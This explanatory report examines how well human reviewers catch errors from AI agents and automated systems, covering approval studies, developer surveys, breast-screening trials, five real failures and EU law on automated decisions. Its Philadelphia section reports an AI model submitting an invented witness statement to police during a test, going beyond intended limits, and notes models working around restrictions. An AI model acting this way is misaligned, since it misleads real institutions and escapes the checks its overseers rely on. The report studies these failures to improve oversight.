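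The standing rules did worst because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the requests came, they approved 133 of 199 unauthorized actions. Only 15 other unauthorized actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Some participants also approved actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take. Of 56 requests for such actions, participants approved 24.

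Both actions in the private information category were unauthorized, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with any task, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and in the other categories a "never" rule would also have blocked necessary actions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to a particular recipient. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so feeling in control did not indicate how well they were protected.

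Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment. The gap remained among the first participants, who were all randomly assigned, but only 16 of them had set standing rules.

### Why 60% in one experiment and 14% in the other?

The two experiments asked people to do quite different jobs.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's participants who decided on every action |
|---|---|---|
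| Main task | Coding, with requests as interruptions | Supervising the assistant |
| What they judged | Computer commands | Plain descriptions with the data, recipient or amount |
| Wrong actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Number of requests | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Share of wrong actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap, because even testers who had seen few requests stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands. The frequency of wrong actions probably matters more. In Yan's study more than a third of the requests were unauthorized, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas a tester who had approved 30 harmless commands had reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do, while Anthropic's testers didn't know anyone was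 interested in their approvals.

The definitions of a wrong action also differ. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while Yan counted anything outside the assigned task, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Among participants who decided on every action, 88% approved that call, and many of them may have done so because they found it useful. Excluding that call, this group blocked about 68% of the unauthorized actions.

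Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can yet say how much each contributes. A bank that asks an employee to approve refunds should expect a result closer to Anthropic's if bad refunds are rare and the employee has other work. It might do better if each request states plainly who gets the money, how much they get, and why.

### What developers choose to check

Two surveys from late 2026 asked developers how they handle requests from coding agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. One interviewee said careful reading defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click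 something".

In the survey, 77% of these developers said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. They look less carefully when a request only reads data or when the agent is working in an isolated environment. A third had become less careful over time.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works badly when a dangerous action looks routine. Reading a file, for example, changes nothing on the computer but can expose a password. Developers also have to predict what a command will do. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

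Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully. In a survey of 203 developers (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), about half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of that half, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent's action may leave no trace in the finished code. For example, an agent could copy customer data to the wrong place while fixing a bug and still write a fix that looks perfect.

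Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with closer checking either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and receive more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

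Developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to live systems or access to sensitive data without checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives the reviewer something concrete to check. Alternatively, careful people may both read diffs and check commands. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

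### Breast screening with one reader or two

The best evidence that people and a predictive model can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to Sweden's standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to a process that used AI.

In the AI group, a model gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI therefore never cleared a woman by itself. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

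*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, every 100 women required about 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The measured reduction was 44%.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
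| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that appear between screening rounds after an examination that found nothing. They matter because a higher detection rate can be misleading if the additional cancers would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse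 on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

MASAI tested one AI system in one country and didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received treatment they didn't need. It also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so their separate effects are unknown. Studies in other countries also found more cancers with AI. In a German study of 463,094 women in ordinary screening, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a Korean study, in which a single radiologist read each image, found 14% more cancers with AI. The review warns against averaging such studies because they were designed to answer different questions.

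The radiologists in MASAI were probably as open to automation bias as those who followed false suggestions in the earlier experiment. But the AI was right much more often, and radiologists could check a wrong mark fairly easily by looking at that part of the image. The process also assigned additional radiologists to the scans most likely to show cancer, instead of spreading them evenly.

### Are people and AI better together?

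MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. A harder test is whether a person and a model together do better than either does alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people made a decision, while tasks where they created something tended to show gains. Combinations also did well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better.

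A reviewer who is less accurate than a model can reduce its accuracy even while catching most of its mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer overrules it 20 times, correcting 6 of its 10 mistakes but changing 14 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, her overrides help only if more than half of them are right. If the model screens payments and a missed fraud costs 19 times as much as a wrong block, overriding it to block a payment helps if she is right more than 5% of the time, while overriding it to release one helps only if she is right more than 95% of the time.

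Other studies of AI in medicine fit this pattern. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a mark on an image is easy to check. The model used in the trial is now several generations old.

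Psychologists have compared statistical formulas with expert judgment for nearly a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) begins with a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 1,000 men who had appeared before the Illinois parole board. Burgess gave each man one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. Among men predicted to keep to their parole, the point system was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Among men predicted to violate it, the system was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the same psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the point system made a prediction for everyone.

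The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such comparisons in a 1954 book and found that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often better. Later reviews had similar results. A 2000 analysis of 136 comparisons found formulas clearly better in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 analysis of 48 comparisons, formulas did better in 52% and experts did better in 10%.

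Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from how researchers set up the contest. The expert and the formula get the same data, there are few possible answers, and whoever does better on average wins. If 30% of people with the same data had the outcome in the past, and the future is like the past, predicting 30% for all such people gives the lowest average squared error. An expert who departs from that figure without additional information can only do worse.

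Experts often have information that a formula lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor has a 90% chance of going to the movies on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But people also see exceptions that aren't real. Meehl proposed recording how often experts are right when they say a case is different, and listening to them only if that record is better than the formula's. Formulas can also become outdated when people and conditions change and the same data no longer mean the same thing.

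### When does review work?

A reviewer needs something to check the system's output against, like the original invoice in the earlier example. The radiologists had the image. Yan's participants got clear descriptions of each action but had to remember which tasks they had assigned. A screen that showed the original request beside each proposed action might have helped them, although Yan didn't test this.

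Reviewers also need few enough cases to give each one proper attention. Automatic screening can reduce the number, but Yan's second group shows that people who are sent the right cases can still miss what is wrong. When an organization knows that an action is never acceptable, a fixed block is more dependable than asking someone each time. Anthropic's check blocks some actions this way, including sending secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

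Rare mistakes are the hardest to catch, and mistakes become rarer as the system improves. If the bank's chatbot gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, an employee who reviews 100 a day will see a bad one about every two weeks and get almost no practice at spotting them. Planted mistakes would give her some practice, but the bank would need a fair number of them to measure her catch rate. If she caught 14 of 100 planted ones, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The bank should also count the correct refunds she refuses, since her catch rate could be high just because she refuses a lot of refunds.

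If the reviewer's catch rate stays low after the bank has improved her screen and reduced her workload, the bank shouldn't count her approval as protection. It can move her to cases where her record is better and rely on refund limits for the rest.

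## What went wrong in real cases?

The experiments with coding testers and simulated assistants examined only the reviewer. In a working system, harm can also start with the data, the decision rule or the software that carries out the action, and even a careful reviewer may be unable to stop it. The consequences in these five cases range from a false tip that no detective read to the deaths of more than 150 people.

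### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. MiDAS was largely rule-based. Programmers wrote its fraud tests instead of fitting a model to past cases, so it was not an automated predictor in the strict sense. But its findings that particular people had committed fraud led to action through the same links as a predictor's output.

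The system looked for conflicts between a worker's claim and her employer's records. It created some of these conflicts itself, because it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over the 13 weeks of a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks, lost her job, and reported no earnings for the other seven. Spread evenly, her pay comes to $500 a week, so her seven honest reports look false.

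The decision rule then treated an unexplained conflict as dishonesty. MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire asking whether she had misled the agency on purpose, and if she didn't answer within ten days, the system could find her responsible for fraud. Many people never saw the questions because the agency often posted them to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check. Some of the cases dated back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

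The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, on top of repaying them. Someone who had received $2,000 could therefore owe $10,000 before interest, which the state could take from her wages and tax refunds. No employee had to agree first. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state document that described MiDAS as designed to work "without human intervention". It also reports that an audit by Michigan's Auditor General found that the system had approved benefits, paid them, and then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back.

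The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began checking the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that 93% of the findings the state had reviewed by then were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) counted roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people. The computer had decided more than 20,000 of these cases without staff involvement, and staff had some involvement in about 28,000.

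Staff involvement did not solve the problem. In August 2017, after expanding its review, the agency announced that 44% of the findings with some staff involvement were wrong, compared with 85% of the fully automatic ones. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so we can't conclude that they halved the error rate. An employee who started from an accusation based on averaged earnings would have needed the actual weekly pay records to see the mistake.

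The decision rule was the main failure. A mismatch in the records is a reason to question the worker, but not answering is not evidence that the worker meant to deceive the agency. The agency could have prevented most of the harm by holding every penalty until an employee had evidence that the worker lied. A second audit, reported by FOX 17 (2016), found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them.

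In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people who had lost money this way could seek damages from the state. That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle their class action, after some of them had waited more than eight years.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself unless the operator behind the wheel took over, so the operator was on the loop.

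The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software had computed. This table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's way |
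| 5.2 | Other object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternately | Switched between standing still and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | Other object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Predicted a collision, but held back from braking |
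| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert |

The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software failed to predict her path because it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her. Someone who has walked steadily toward a lane for three seconds will probably enter it, but the software kept treating her as newly detected. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

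The decision rule then used up the remaining time. According to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, Uber's developers had disabled emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. When the software predicted a collision, it suppressed any response for one second to avoid reacting to a false alarm. It then braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually and alerted the operator.

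This rule left out the benefit of a slower impact. The car was traveling at about 43 miles per hour, roughly 23 meters from Herzberg, when the software predicted the collision. If the brakes had engaged instantly and slowed the car at 7 meters per second squared, a hard stop, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles per hour instead of about 39. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at the lower speed.

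Uber relied on the operator to cover for these limits, but its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. She would have had to notice Herzberg herself, but Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that she was looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Soon after the crash, she had told NTSB investigators that she was monitoring the car's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

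People still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the operator. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

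An attentive operator could probably have braked in time, and a second operator or a camera that detected inattention would have made it more likely that someone was paying attention. But Uber had given one person a long, monotonous watch for a rare event, and Bainbridge had found 35 years earlier that people are poorly suited to this task. Changing the software was the better remedy. Uber told the NTSB that its revised version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, and its developers knew which crash they had to avoid when they revised the software.

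### A bag of chips at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating chips outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras fed a weapon-detection system called Omnilert, which flagged him as possibly holding a gun. Police arrived with their weapons drawn and handcuffed him.

Human reviewers had already canceled the alert. A timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows how the police came anyway:

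- At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert sent the alert for review.
- At 7:05 to 7:06, two school safety managers and a police department official reviewed it and canceled it.
- At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23, the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

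The prediction was wrong, but a false alarm alone doesn't show that the school had set up the detector badly. Many people could die if the detector missed a real gun, so a school has good reason to choose a low threshold and have people check the alerts. That arrangement worked for the first two minutes, when the reviewers promptly examined the alert and made the right decision.

Their decision controlled only one of the routes to the police. Under the school system's procedure, a canceled alert leads to no further action, but Omnilert also notifies other administrators "for awareness purposes", and any of them could still call the police. The timeline doesn't show whether the principal had seen the cancellation, which had gone out at least 11 minutes before the call. The uncertainty in the original output was also lost. Omnilert had flagged a possible weapon for people to check, but the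 officers were responding to a report of a person who had one.

The school system could have prevented this by notifying other staff only after the reviewers confirmed an alert, or by requiring anyone calling the police about an alert to check its status first. The precinct could also have phoned the reviewers while its officers were on their way. Any of these steps would have taken little effort, because the correct answer had been available for 17 minutes when the first officer arrived.

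People disagree about what failed. Government Technology reports that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the use of the system. Her position is reasonable if you consider only the detector and its reviewers, whose job was to separate false alarms from real ones. But for Allen, the system included everyone who received an alert and could act on it. AFRO reports that the school system later said it would retrain staff.

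The family and others also argued that the detector was racially biased, because Allen is Black, according to WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert*. Maryland's inspector general for education found no bias. According to the Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the movement of Allen's hand, not the bag, had triggered the alert, and that staff needed more training. A single false alarm is weak evidence either way. Testing for bias would require comparing how often the detector wrongly flags students of different races when they make similar movements.

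### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and press reports put the number of children killed at about 120. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26, so most public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

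The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked on targets in parallel and may have prepared some in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But at that pace, it would have been hard to make time for additional checks.

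The reported failure began with a years-old US intelligence classification of the site as military. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of American press reports, describes commercial satellite images from 2018 that showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, so their correct observation went about seven years without reaching the people who needed it.

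Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. If so, the recommendation was wrong because Maven relied on an outdated description of the site, and a more capable model could have made the same recommendation from the same description. As with the misread invoice, someone could detect the error only by checking the record against what it described, in this case by looking at a recent picture of the site.

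Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) also reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as Palantir designed it but staff relied on it for a check it did not perform.

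Other reported causes had little to do with AI. US officials told journalists about ignored warnings, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on staffing cuts and a weakened office for protecting civilians. The newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes further than Bloomberg's reporting, in which AI is one of several causes. Planners without Maven could have chosen the site from the same outdated record, though a slower process would have given analysts more time to look at it.

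David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, though he was not reporting an official finding. Even if he is right, this leaves open the more important question of whether that person had independent information about the target. It is also unclear which AI models played a role. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

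On the reported facts, the military might have prevented the deaths by linking the 2019 observation to the database its planners used, or by blocking any target whose description nobody had verified against recent images. Such a block would work even when an approver is rushed or trusts the software, but it would have slowed the campaign. The findings could change this assessment when they are released, which may take time. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, describes a delay to a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike.

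### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real, unsolved murder. The company had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police describe open cases and ask the public for information.

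Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text the model generated for the site's form: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nothing, and the page did not describe the killer. The text was a plausible continuation of the form because it resembled what a witness might write. It became harmful when software submitted it to a real police department.

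Anthropic's decision rule was a set of written instructions that barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions. Anthropic acknowledged that they "did not rule out form submissions". In the OpenClaw incident, the agent lost an instruction that would have covered the deletions. Here the instructions remained in place, but a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of. The model had to decide for itself whether a false witness statement counted as "destructive".

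The interface was the larger failure, because it connected a test to the live internet. Anthropic could have used stored copies of the pages, so that submitted forms reached no one. It could also have let the model read live pages but blocked the type of web request that normally submits forms. Blocking these requests would have prevented many harmless example tasks too, but testing whether a model can fill in a form does not require sending it to anyone.

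No person approved the submission. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find the tip in its test logs until September 28, 72 days later. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records. A filter had marked it as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic's instructions and monitoring played no part in stopping it, and a slightly different message might have passed the filter and taken up a detective's time.

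Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and others and calls their real-world impact "minimal". The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". These judgments are compatible, since the spam filter limited the damage but Anthropic was still slow to find out.

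Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior. It also said it was changing its training to make further misbehavior less likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Cutting off access is more dependable, because it works even if the training doesn't. The company attributed most of the behaviors in its report to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing in the published account suggests that the model was blocked. It seems to have completed a task with poorly set limits in an obvious way.

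### Comparing the five

| Case | Wrong output | How it took effect | Where people were | What could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Conflicting records classified as fraud | A rule that counted silence against the worker, and automatic penalties | Absent from many findings, involved in others | No penalty without evidence of intent |
| Tempe | Changing classifications and no correct path | A rule that delayed braking and then braked gently | On the loop, distracted, and alerted 0.2 seconds before impact | Earlier braking, or an attentive operator |
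| Kenwood | A hand movement classified as a possible gun | A telephone call outside the alert system | Three reviewers canceled the alert, but a principal reported it | Notifying other staff only after confirmation |
| Minab, as reported | A school recommended as a military target | Approval based on outdated intelligence | Probably in the loop, relying on software for a check it didn't make | A block on targets without recent verification |
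| Philadelphia | An invented witness statement | Live web access during a test | Absent until someone examined the logs | Stored copies of web pages |

The outputs were wrong in all five cases, but a better model was not the only possible protection in any of them. Michigan could have held its penalties, and Kenwood's reviewers had caught the detector's mistake. Tempe comes closest to a pure failure of prediction, but even there a different braking rule would have reduced the impact speed.

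In four of the cases, people relied on a safeguard that was weaker than they assumed. Uber relied on an operator who wasn't watching. Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to notice old data, and Anthropic relied on instructions that had a gap. At Kenwood, the Baltimore County school system relied on a cancellation that did not stop everyone who had seen the alert. In Michigan, by contrast, the agency had deliberately left the safeguard out. An organization can look for such weaknesses before an accident by naming who or what performs each check and testing whether it happens. The school system could have found its weakness by sending a practice alert, canceling it, and seeing who still called the police.

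The cases also differ in how much time people had to intervene and what they could repair afterwards. Michigan had years to correct its findings and could refund the money, although a refund doesn't restore a lost home or a damaged reputation. At Kenwood, a phone call at any point in 17 minutes would have been enough. In Tempe, the software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, so after that point only an automatic response could have helped. The missile strike in Minab could not be undone, but the outdated record could have been corrected at any time since at least 2019.

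These five cases don't show how often such systems fail. They are well known because something went wrong, and a detector that makes one serious mistake in a million alerts can produce the same headline as one that makes a mistake in every hundred. Calculating a rate for Kenwood's detector would require knowing how many alerts it sends, how many involve real weapons and how many weapons it misses. The collection also makes human review look worse than it is, because cases in which a reviewer stopped a wrong action rarely reach the news. But some failures never come to light either, and the public learned of the Philadelphia tip only because Anthropic searched its own logs and published what it found. Michigan's review comes closest to a real error rate because the state rechecked thousands of findings, but its 93% is a share of accusations, not of all benefit claims, and it doesn't count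 any fraud that MiDAS missed.

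## What does the law require of the human?

EU law restricts important decisions that software makes alone. A public agency in the EU would need specific legal authority and safeguards to let a computer find people guilty of fraud without any employee agreeing, as Michigan did. Other laws describe what a person supervising an automated system must be able to do, but they mostly place the duties on companies and agencies rather than on that person.

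### The word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A block on a single €400 camera purchase probably isn't significant enough, but an automatic refusal of a mortgage would be.

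There are three exceptions. An organization may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organization can't avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If a bank employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal without reading it, the decisions are still solely automated under the guidelines. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

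### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the decisions, in effect arguing that it supplied only predictions and left the decision rule to its customers.

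The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that argument in December 2023. According to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a Verfassungsblog commentary, this was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges checked three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
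- The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score, so this condition was met.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Producing the score was itself the automated decision, because the score played a determining role in whether the applicant got credit. This was true even if a bank employee handled the application afterwards.

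The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. OQ could therefore be left without an explanation from either company. The court's reading closes this gap and makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The German court had to decide whether Germany's law on credit scoring provided one.

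In February 2025, the court dealt with the secrecy problem in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people can require the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The SCHUFA ruling does not treat every credit score as a decision. According to *SCHUFA case*, by the law firm TLT, a score may fall outside Article 22 if the lender gives it little weight. The same score can therefore be a decision at one bank and only an input at another, just as a fraud score's effect depends on how a bank connects it to payments. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. If a bank's staff follow almost every low score, the bank would need evidence of what they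 examined to show that they made the decisions themselves.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also reluctant. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that the Council's first compromise had dropped the new structure.

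The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a later compromise, from April, that keeps the prohibition but relaxes the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work equally well. The April text would clarify that a decision made by software alone can be necessary even if there are other ways to make it. A lender could then argue that automatic refusals are necessary to handle thousands of applications, even though its staff could in principle read each one.

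The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The package was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), so the original Article 22 continues to apply.

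### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring, but the credit category excludes models that detect financial fraud. The Act therefore treats a bank's loan model as high-risk, but not the fraud model that scored the camera payment.

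The developer must enable the person overseeing the system to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in this table assume she is a loan officer.

| What she must be able to do | Example | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants | She sees one application at a time, so a pattern of errors is hard to spot |
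| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust the model too much | Trained physicians who knew about AI's errors still followed wrong advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 0.08 is a probability of default or only a rank | The score may be badly calibrated |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She approves a loan that the model would refuse | She needs time and information that the model lacks |
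| Stop the system safely | She halts automatic refusals after a faulty update | Applicants wait while the system is off |

Article 14 imposes no duty on the loan officer. The developer has to build the tools, and under Article 26 the bank has to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that assigns an untrained employee to a well-designed system breaches that duty, even if she does her best.

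An additional rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person accepts 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. But the second check adds little if both work from the same blurry photograph. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. This exception weakens the rule in areas where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

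Baum and Laux point out that people often treat Article 22 and Article 14 as if they required the same kind of human involvement. Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires someone able and prepared to correct the system. A bank can satisfy either one and still have a problem with the other. Suppose its software refuses loans automatically while a trained, attentive officer watches and can reverse any refusal. That could be good oversight under Article 14, but any refusal she doesn't intervene in is still solely automated, so the bank needs an exception under Article 22. If she instead decides every application herself using a model that nobody has explained to her, the bank may avoid Article 22 but fall short of the AI Act.

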